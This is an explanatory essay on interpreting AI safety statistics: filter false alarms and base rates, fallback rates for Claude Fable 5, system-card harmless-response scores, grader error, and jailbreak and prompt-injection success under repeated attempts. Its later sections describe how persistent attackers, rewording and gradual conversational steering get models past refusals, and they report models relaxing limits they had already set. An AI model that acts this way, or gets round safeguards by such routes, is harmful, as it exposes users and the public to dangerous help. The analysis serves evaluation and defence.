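| Filter never fires | 0 | none | 99.99% |

The 0.05% comes from Anthropic's work on filters called Constitutional Classifiers, discussed later. Like a redaction tool that removes nothing, the filter that never flags anything gets a high accuracy score, here slightly higher than the other three.

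A filter with low precision can still be useful. A request that the 1% filter blocks is 94 times as likely to be harmful as an average request, and the filter lets 99% of harmless requests through. It blocks about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, compared with about five for the 0.05% filter. Whether 105 is too many depends on how much damage a harmful answer could do and how much a needless block hurts the user.

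### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models had filters. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting the result is the base-rate fallacy.

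Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. It would log about a million records a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events. He assumed that two of those events were attempted intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 or lower for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, lowering its recall to 70% would reduce the share of real alarms only to 58%. But with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be real.

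He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms. In published tests, the detectors that looked for unusual behavior had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than this standard allowed. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting it, though he doubted their results would carry over to real networks.

The argument rests partly on how people respond to alarms. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on research in places such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. A security officer who gets 98 false alarms for every two real ones may stop checking, and then the detector's recall makes little difference.

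Axelsson's concern about whether people believe an alarm doesn't carry over directly to a filter that blocks requests automatically, since the filter works whether or not anyone believes it. It can go on blocking with a precision of 1%, even though 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. The concern applies in full where people review what a filter flags.

### What a balanced test can't measure

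Developers often test filters on sets with many harmful prompts so that they have enough to measure recall. But if half of the test prompts are harmful, precision in the test is almost useless for predicting precision in use. The table shows the precision of two filters, both with 95% recall, as harmful requests become rarer.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision, 1% false alarm rate | Precision, 0.05% false alarm rate |
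|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 16% |

Both filters score nearly perfectly on the balanced test, less than one percentage point apart. But when only 1 in 10,000 inputs is a target, one filter's blocks are correct 17 times as often as the other's.

About three-quarters of the prompts in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test of the Jev filter were harmful, and 96.3% of the filter's blocks were correct (its precision). If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, and recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, about one block in 1,100 would be correct. That figure is too pessimistic for ordinary traffic because the researchers chose harmless prompts that sounded alarming. The filter would presumably raise fewer false alarms on everyday requests, such as those for recipes.

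A developer can apply the formula to recall and false alarm rates from a balanced test only if the harmless test prompts resemble what users send. Axelsson had a similar doubt about the largest evaluation of intrusion detectors at the time, funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. Its designers used new attacks in the final test but, he believed, kept the same kind of background traffic. Detectors caught far fewer of the new attacks, while their false alarm rates hardly changed, perhaps because the test included no new kinds of harmless traffic.

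Small tests also can't measure very low false alarm rates. If a filter blocks none of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. In the service with 10 million requests, that rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms and a precision of 3%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.3% from one of 0.05% takes many thousands of harmless prompts, which are easiest to get from real traffic.

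### Claude Fable 5 and "less than 5% of sessions"

Anthropic gave a figure from real use when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model came with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a filter fired, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The company said that the filters "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions". It also restated this as more than 95% of sessions having no fallback at all.

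This figure counts every session in which a filter fired, rightly or wrongly. It measures something different from refusal scores on harmful test prompts, such as those Anthropic later published for Fable 5.1. It doesn't measure misses, so a filter that never fired would score a perfect 0%. It does put a rough ceiling on false alarms, because if harmful sessions are rare, nearly all sessions with a fallback are harmless. If the filters fired in 4% of sessions and one session in 10,000 was harmful, at most one fallback session in 400 would involve a harmful request.

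Anthropic might not count all the others as mistakes. For the launch, it had Fable fall back to Opus on most requests related to biology and chemistry, because it no longer trusted a narrow filter to stop a well-resourced attacker. When a student asked about cell division and got an answer from Opus, the filter had worked as intended. For the student, it was still a false alarm, because it withheld Fable's help with a harmless question.

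The rate also depends on whether it counts sessions or requests. A session can contain many requests, and it counts if even one of them triggers a fallback. If every session had 20 requests and fallbacks were independent, a 5% session rate would mean that about one request in 390 triggered a fallback.

The average also doesn't show which users were most affected. Suppose 3% of sessions were about biology or chemistry, and 90% of those had a fallback, compared with 1% of all other sessions. The overall rate would be 3.7%, which is under 5%, even though the model would be nearly useless to biologists. Anthropic didn't publish the real breakdown, but outside tests suggest that it was very uneven.

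DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) collects results from several organizations that tried to evaluate Fable in its first days. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report, gives results for 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, 15 in each of eight subjects.

| Tester | Material | Share refused or passed to Opus |
|---|---|---|
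| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |
| Unsigned test | Biology, chemistry, medicine and virology | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| Unsigned test | Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security | 0 of 60 |

These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure, since benchmarks contain much more science than everyday use does. The results also show how much an average depends on the mix of questions. The unsigned report's headline false positive rate is 36% (43 of 120), but the same filter would have had a much lower rate with more philosophy questions and fewer chemistry questions.

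The unsigned test is too small to support finer conclusions. Fable's filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 in virology. The report takes this as evidence that the filter reacts more strongly to introductory material than to virology, the field of greatest concern, but a gap of four questions could easily be chance. The larger contrast, between biology and mathematics, is convincing, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up. The filter blocked no computer security questions, which seems to conflict with Vals AI's result. This may be because the filter reacts to hands-on hacking tasks and ignores textbook questions about security.

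The effect was large for users in the affected fields. In Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus answered the questions it refused and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Even trivial questions could set off the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model in launch week, although the same question soon worked normally.

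### The August retuning

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote its rules for which content to block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the filter on new examples. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should now get Fable's own answers to most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Anthropic says professional biologists and drug developers can't yet rely on the model.

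The announcement gives neither a false alarm rate nor a miss rate, so the 85% reduction in all biology fallbacks doesn't show how much came from fewer false alarms and how much from more misses. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. If the new filter misses nothing important that the launch filter caught, then at least 85% of the launch filter's biology fallbacks were on requests Anthropic is now willing to let Fable answer. By that standard, the launch filter's precision in biology was at most 15%. If the new filter does miss more, some of the reduction came from letting through requests it should have caught.

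Anthropic had expected the false alarms and gave two reasons for accepting them. One was that a malicious user could get substantial help from Fable in developing a biological weapon, so missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic. The other was that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

It is reasonable to block 105 harmless requests to stop one harmful one if a single miss could contribute to an epidemic, especially when the people blocked still get an answer from a capable model. But the benefit depends on how many dangerous requests the filter stops, which a fallback rate doesn't measure. Blocking also harms some people more than it harms the average user. A cancer researcher who loses access to the best model for most of her work is worse off than a hundred people who each lose one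 answer.

Better labels wouldn't remove the difficulty entirely. Anthropic points out that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and that skilled attackers can present dangerous work as ordinary research. Two people could send the same request with opposite intentions. A filter that sees only the text must allow both requests or block both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

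### Small shares of 800 million people

Rare cases can still involve many people. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15%, some of them the same people, have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that these shares amounted to 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

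OpenAI also tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. Automated graders judged that 92% of its responses in the mental health test and 91% in the self-harm and suicide test were what OpenAI wanted, compared with 27% and 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.

OpenAI picked test conversations that were especially likely to produce bad responses, and it says that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. Multiplying the 9% error rate by 1.2 million people therefore doesn't show how many suicidal people ChatGPT fails each week. The real number could be much lower than the result, 108,000. The 91% doesn't show how well ChatGPT responds to those 1.2 million people either, because it comes from different conversations.

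For actual use, OpenAI gave only a relative improvement, an estimated 65% drop in responses that fell short of its standard in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rate, readers can't work out how many people still get poor responses. If each person got one response, a fall from 10% to 3.5% would leave 42,000 people a week with a poor one, and a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200.

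Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, so the standard itself is uncertain. An automated grader's score of 91% therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's written guidelines, and many clinicians would have judged some responses differently.

Base rates affect the estimates of prevalence as well. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that to find a useful share of rare conversations, its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms, and it makes the same comparison with a test for a rare disease that Axelsson did. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the users who express suicidal intent, and flags 0.15% of all users. The true number depends heavily on its false alarm rate:

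| False alarm rate | True share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.175% | 1.4 million |
| 0.05% | 0.125% | 1.0 million |
| 0.1% | 0.063% | 0.5 million |

These error rates are invented, and OpenAI may have corrected its estimates for such errors. But it did not publish its detector's recall or false alarm rate, and it warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly.

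OpenAI's later update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. These percentages are harder to convert into numbers of people because the update gives no starting scores and no new estimate of how many users are affected. Without a starting score, an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

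### Screening twice

One way to reduce false alarms without checking every request thoroughly is to use two filters in sequence. A cheap first screen flags anything that might be harmful, and a slower, stricter check examines only what the first has flagged. The system blocks a request only if both filters flag it. The rates then multiply:

combined recall = r₁ × r₂

combined false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

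In the same example of 10 million requests, the first screen has a recall of 98% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The second check has a recall of 97% and a false alarm rate of 1% on the requests that reach it.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | |
| Flagged by the first screen | 980 | 499,950 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by both | about 951 | about 5,000 | 16% |

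Neither filter is remarkable alone, but together they reach about 95% recall with a false alarm rate of 0.05%. The first screen raises the share of harmful requests from 1 in 10,000 in all traffic to about 1 in 500 among those sent to the strict second check. A much larger share of the strict check's flags are therefore correct than if it ran on all traffic. If the strict check costs 20 times as much per request as the first screen, using both costs twice as much as the first screen alone, while running the strict check on everything would cost 20 times as much.

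The second check lowers recall, because it misses about 29 more harmful requests and cannot recover the 20 that the first screen missed. A system that blocks a request when either filter flags it misses fewer harmful requests but raises more false alarms. When Moore and colleagues combined two de-identification tools this way, about four in five removals were unnecessary.

The multiplication works only if r₂ and f₂ describe the second check's performance on the requests the first screen passes to it. A developer who measures them on ordinary requests will probably be too optimistic, because the harmless requests the first screen passes on are the ones that look suspicious. If both filters react to the word "virus", the second might wrongly flag 20% of these harmless requests instead of 1%. The combined false alarm rate would then be 1%, and precision would fall back below 1%.

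The second check can also be a person. OpenAI says it combines automated systems with human review to identify and block harmful material. People may judge context better than a classifier, but they work more slowly. At one minute each, the 500,930 requests flagged by the first screen in the example would take a single reviewer more than 1,000 eight-hour days. The 5,950 flagged by both filters would take about 12 days. If a team has time to review only a tenth of the first group and picks requests at random, at least nine-tenths of the harmful requests go unreviewed, however good the team's judgment is.

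Axelsson worried that false alarms would lead a security officer to stop looking. Even a diligent review team can reach the worst cases too late when it has too much to review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up.

OpenAI refers some cases to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Two hundred referrals could result from careful selection among thousands of flagged conversations or from a detector that misses most threats. An outsider would need to know how many conversations OpenAI's systems flagged, how many its staff reviewed and how many referrals proved justified to tell which. OpenAI's reports are due to begin in early 2027.

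## What one published 95 percent safety score contains

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1 that gives the model a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% (± 0.73%). This is the share of answers that did not help with the harm when Anthropic sent the model requests that were harmful or clearly broke the company's usage policy. The other 5.33%, about one in 19, did help. Anthropic also published enough detail about the test to show what the percentage depends on.

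The score describes an older model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its successor came out on November 9 and has its own system card. The old score may not hold for the successor, since Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored more than two points apart on the same test.

### The same model at 94.67% and 99.53%

Anthropic ran the test in two configurations. On the API, which developers use to build their own products, the model received only the request. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, it also received a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that included safety guidance.

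| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's misses from one in 19 to about one in 213. It also changed the ranking. Fable 5.1 scored lowest of the four on the API but practically tied for highest on claude.ai, where Opus 5 came last. A company that builds a tutoring app on the API writes its own system prompt, so neither score applies to its product.

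Both scores also leave out the safety filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so users may have more protection than the scores measure. If the filters caught nine-tenths of the harmful answers, 94.67% would become about 99.5%. Filters that cover only biology and hacking might block few harmful answers about drugs. Anthropic's hacking filters flagged essentially all the harmful examples when tested separately, but those examples came from a different test than the one behind these scores.

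Testing the model without the filters makes its false alarm rate look lower. In a companion test of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. In actual use, the filters can still send many of a biologist's questions to a weaker model, so she can't conclude from these rates that Fable 5.1 would answer nearly all of them.

### Sixteen policy areas in one average

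The test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, so a model can score well overall and still do poorly in one area, just as a de-identification tool with high overall recall can do poorly in one category. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to illegal substances, and smaller parts of it to disordered eating and targeted violence.

Illegal substances accounted for more than half of the overall gap of 1.67 points. If all 16 areas had equal weight, the score for that area must have been at least 13 points lower than Opus 5's (1.67 × ½ × 16). This is a rough estimate, because the fall could have been smaller if the area had more than its share of the prompts.

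Anthropic gives separate API rates on single requests for child safety (99.90%), suicide and self-harm (99.30%), disordered eating (95.69%) and elections (99.67%). All four are above the overall rate, so some of the other areas must be below it. If we leave out elections, which had its own set of 300 harmful prompts, and again assume equal weights, the other 13 areas would average 93.8%. That could mean all 13 scored about 94%, or twelve scored 99% and one scored 32%. Someone building a drug counselling service would need to know which of these is closer to the truth.

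The pooled rate also combines results across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, so a model could do worse in Hindi and still have a good average. A developer whose users mostly write in Hindi can't tell from that rate how safe the model is for them.

### What counted as a harmful answer

In one test conversation about drugs, Fable 5.1 declined to give the injection dose the user asked for but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says the model commonly refuses the explicit request and then gives related practical detail. Anthropic had also found that Opus 5's answers in some conversations about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than the company wanted.

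Anthropic deliberately grades these answers strictly to see more kinds of failure. Many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use, and some readers might consider advice on safer injection a good answer, so the 5.33% is not the share of answers that were dangerous. Strict grading helps a developer find problems to fix, but it makes the percentage harder for outsiders to interpret.

The grader can also make mistakes. OpenAI uses automated graders for many of its safety tests, and Anthropic used a Claude model to grade its test of political even-handedness. If h is the share of answers that are really harmful, m the share of those that the grader misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then:

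share flagged = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f

Each of these invented pairs of error rates would produce a reported score of 94.67%:

| Harmful answers the grader misses | Harmless answers it flags | True harmless response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 92.4% |
| 10% | 0% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 2% | 96.2% |
| 10% | 4% | 98.5% |

The base-rate problem also affects the scoring. Harmful answers are rare in such a test, so if a grader wrongly flags a few percent of the harmless ones, those errors can make up most of the reported failures.

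Developers run into grader errors. OpenAI found that one version of GPT-5.2 scored lower than its predecessor on a test that uses known tricks to get around a model's safeguards. It attributed some of the errors to "grader issues", so the model's actual decline was smaller than the drop in its score. The automatic scoring in the test of the Jev filter also counted some harmless answers as failures. Human ratings are not a perfect standard either, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers about mental health often disagreed.

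To estimate a grader's error rates, a developer would need people to check random samples of both the answers it flagged and the answers it passed. Checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no misses.

### One request or a whole conversation

The score changes again when Anthropic grades whole conversations. Its policy experts describe a user, including the user's aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then plays that user and gradually steers the conversation toward something harmful. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

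| Area | Single requests, API | Conversations, API | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (± 6%) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (± 14%) | 94% (± 7%) |
| Elections | 99.67% | 90% (± 5%) | 88% (± 6%) |

The extra chances to fail in a conversation explain little of the drop in the child safety score. If the model handled 99.90% of requests correctly and its errors were independent, it would get through ten in a row 99% of the time. For it to pass only 84% of ten-request conversations, its accuracy per request would have to fall to 98.3%.

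The gradual steering probably matters more. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In some of the child safety conversations, it accepted an academic or protective reason for the questions and gave specific information about grooming tactics. Anthropic judged that this information would not meaningfully help an abuser, because it is available in literature written to protect children.

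Anthropic grades each area by its own rules and warns against comparing them, so the 60% for suicide and self-harm doesn't mean that the model did worse there than in child safety. One weakness it describes is that the model sometimes implied that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, though only in answers that discouraged self-harm and directed the user toward human support. Anthropic still considers such statements undesirable and changed the claude.ai system prompt before launch to reduce them.

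The system prompt greatly improved the results for child safety and self-harm but not for elections, where the difference between 90% and 88% is within the margin of error. A developer can't assume an instruction that works in one area will work in another.

The conversation score is more relevant than the single-request score for a product where people have long conversations with the model. But the conversation score depends on how persistent and skilled the simulated user is, and most real users aren't following a script designed to make the model fail.

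### What the ± covers

The ± appears to be a 95% margin for sampling error, meaning how much the score might vary by chance if Anthropic used a different set of similar prompts. In the election test, a score of 99.67% on 300 prompts means one failure. The standard 95% margin of error for one failure in 300 is about 0.65 points, and Anthropic gives 0.66.

The margins also indicate how large the tests were. A margin of 14 points around 60% implies about 50 self-harm conversations, so the 94% on claude.ai would mean about three failures. The child safety margin implies about 150 conversations. Anthropic gives no margin for the 100% on claude.ai, presumably because the usual formula gives zero when nothing fails. But a model that failed 2% of such conversations would have about a one-in-20 chance of passing all 150. The formula also works badly for scores just below 100%, such as the 99.90% ±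 0.15% for single requests about child safety, a range that extends past 100%.

A margin of error can understate even sampling error if failures cluster. Anthropic's new test of influence operations, such as networks of fake social media accounts, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If a model passed 90% of these 160 conversations and the results were independent, the margin would be about 5 points. If all ten conversations in each scenario had the same result, the test would be equivalent to only 16 observations, and the margin would be about 15 points.

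The ± doesn't account for the choice of what to test. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for the older model Claude Opus 4.1. That test was in English only, and Anthropic has since updated its evaluations, so the score can't be compared directly with Fable 5.1's. The two scores' margins are far from overlapping, and a reader who compared them anyway might conclude that the share of harmful answers had more than quadrupled. Anthropic runs some older models on the current test so that readers can compare them fairly.

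The ± margin also doesn't cover grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 4% of harmless answers, Anthropic could test ten times as many prompts and get a narrower margin around a score that was still wrong. The margin also doesn't account for changes in what people ask after launch or differences between the test prompts and real requests.

### What readers still can't work out

Anthropic published a lower score than its previous models had received, named the area mainly responsible for the lower score, reported false refusals and described some of the failures in words. It could truthfully have advertised only the 99.53% figure. The descriptions of failures are more useful for judging the model's weaknesses than a more precise score would be.

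A reader can't work out the rate for most of the 16 policy areas or any of the seven languages, how often the grader was wrong, or how severe each failure was. The margin of error around 94.67% suggests about 3,600 independent answers, of which about 190 failed. The score would be the same whether all 190 gave slightly too much detail about safer drug use or one of them instead gave working instructions for a weapon.

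Anthropic compares the rate with those of earlier models, not with a minimum score for release, so readers can't tell how low a rate would have delayed the launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the biological risk tests for the newer model. He agrees with Anthropic that the results did not call for a higher risk level, but wants to know what number would have called for one.

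### OpenAI's 91.5%

On the day Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, describes another set of tests, the "Production Benchmarks".

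| | Anthropic's 94.67% | OpenAI's 91.5% | OpenAI's Production Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test material | Harmful requests in 16 policy areas | Attempts to get forbidden help with hacking | Difficult conversations based on real use |
| What counts as a success | The answer doesn't help with the harm | The model refuses | The answer and any actions comply with OpenAI's policies |

Scores of 94.67% and 91.5% don't show that Fable is safer than Astra. Jailbreaks are usually harder to resist than direct requests, so one model could get both scores on different tests. The companies also count successes differently. If a model declines to write a phishing email but explains how to recognise one, it might pass a test of harmlessness and fail a test that counts only refusals. Each company applies its own policy, so the same answer about drugs could pass at one company and fail at the other.

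Developers also make tests harder as models improve. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. In the earlier jailbreak test for GPT-5.2, it removed the prompts that all its models had consistently handled safely. If a model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts, it scores 95%. Removing 600 prompts that every model passes lowers the same model's score to 87.5%.

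Selecting prompts that defeated an older model can exaggerate a new model's progress. Suppose two models each resist 90% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated. On a test containing only attacks that beat the first model, the first would score 0% and the second 90%. The Astra card describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that OpenAI generated with attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects those earlier models to score lower. If it built the test behind the 91.5% the same way, some of the improvement from 59% could be due to the choice of prompts.

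Some of the measured robustness is probably real. Half of the prompts in each of the card's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra's refusal rates were high on these tests, so it had probably learned more than how to recognise the attacks it was trained on. The next section covers OpenAI's separate results for attackers that can try repeatedly.

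Test configuration varies even within OpenAI's card. OpenAI ran the Production Benchmarks and jailbreak tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, but it tested answers to teenagers with its protections for under-18s switched on. It also warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards.

To rank companies' models, someone has to give them the same prompts in comparable configurations and grade the answers by the same rules. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes an outside test of several companies' models together, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the jailbreak tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best worst-case safety score, 82%, compared with 12% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and 4% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Those gaps are too large to attribute to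 differences in how companies report their results. But in the same report, GPT-5.2 also scored 92.14% on a different test, which combined text and images, so even a shared set of tests doesn't produce one safety percentage per model.

### Before and after safeguards

A refusal rate also doesn't show outsiders how much harm a model could do if an attacker got past its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report both what a model can do before they add safeguards and how well the safeguards work. A model with weak safeguards may seem safe only because it knows too little to be dangerous, and the same safeguards could become a serious problem in a more capable successor.

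The researchers, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four models that are now old. They first used chemistry questions that measure potentially dangerous knowledge but are harmless enough not to trigger refusals, then turned them into realistic requests from someone who might be making a chemical weapon.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
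| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

A company reporting only the first column would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky. In the second column, o1, Claude and Gemini look similar, but an attacker who got around o1's safeguards would have had access to more chemistry knowledge. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so the first column is an approximation. They chose arbitrary risk thresholds, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, to illustrate the method.

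A 2025 survey of company reports found that Anthropic had published results only for versions of Claude that rarely refused, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1.

"Without safeguards" can mean different things, though. Bowen and colleagues mean a model before any safety measures, including training to refuse. When Anthropic and OpenAI test Fable 5.1 and Astra without production safeguards, the models have already been trained to refuse. The 94.67% was therefore measured after one safeguard and before several others, so it can't serve as the "before" figure that Bowen and colleagues ask for.

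Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That makes a miss on a weapons request much more serious than it would be for a model without such knowledge. A reader would want to know the harmless response rate for weapons requests alone, with the production filters on, but the 94.67% combines those requests with all the others and was measured without the filters.

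## Repeated attempts, rare failures and severe ones

A developer often sends each test prompt once, but a person who wants forbidden help can keep asking. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and every try has an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 14 tries will succeed about half the time, and at least one of 59 tries about 95% of the time. The chance that all n tries fail is 0.95ⁿ, the same calculation as for missed identifiers in a long document.

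Another model could also refuse 95% of harmful requests by always answering the same 5% and never answering the rest. Repeating a request to this model would not change the result. The table shows the chance that someone with one particular request gets an answer from each of these two models and from one in between, which never answers half of the requests and answers each request in the other half one time in ten.

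| Tries | Every request succeeds 5% of the time | Half succeed 10% of the time, half never | 5% always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 14 | 51% | 39% | 5% |
| 59 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 5% |

All three models would score 95% on a test that tries each prompt once. To find out which pattern holds, a developer has to send the same prompts many times and report how the failures are spread across the prompts.

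### What repeated tests have found

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without jailbreaks. For each question, they first took one answer with random sampling turned off, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. They used another model to judge which answers were harmful.

| Model | Harmful answer on a single try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
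|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 never failed on 73% of the questions in 10,000 tries at each. If its chance of failing had been 1% on every question, it would have failed on practically all of them. Real models therefore fall between the two extremes, and a single-try score doesn't show where. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same single-try score, but Llama eventually failed on ten percentage points more of the questions.

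Rewording a question can matter more than repeating it, and a model that never fails on a given prompt may still fail when the same request is worded differently. The researchers had a model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of almost every question, none intended to trick the model being tested. For one question about making someone feel inferior, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst paraphrase.

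Anthropic's published results for Fable 5.1 on prompt injection also show how failures cluster. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow it. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker 200 times on each of 40 coding scenarios. The two middle columns show the number of scenarios in which at least one attack would have succeeded at the two extremes.

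| System | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken if successes fell in as few as possible | If every attempt had the same chance | Actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 4 | 40 | 31 |
| Fable 5.1 with injection detectors | 2.05% | 1 | 39 | 18 |
| Opus 5 with injection detectors | 0.39% | 1 | 22 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 1 | 18 | 7 |

The attacker's success rate was 2.05%, but with 200 tries it broke 45% of the scenarios. The test was severe, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on these same scenarios. The first two rows also provide little information about Fable itself. In the test without detectors, the older Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, because a filter had classed most of them as hacking. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable answered.

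OpenAI reports one set of jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra by the number of attempts the attacker gets, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier models. In Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own injection test, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That gain of less than four points would cut the chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks succeeds from 98% to 19%.

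A developer can also watch for repeated attempts and ban users who make them. If each try succeeds with probability p, and each failed try gets the user banned with probability d, the chance of succeeding before a ban is p / (p + (1 − p)d). With p at 5% and d at 10%, that is 34%, no matter how many times the user is willing to try. But a banned user may be able to open another account, and nobody can ban someone who runs a downloaded model.

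### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

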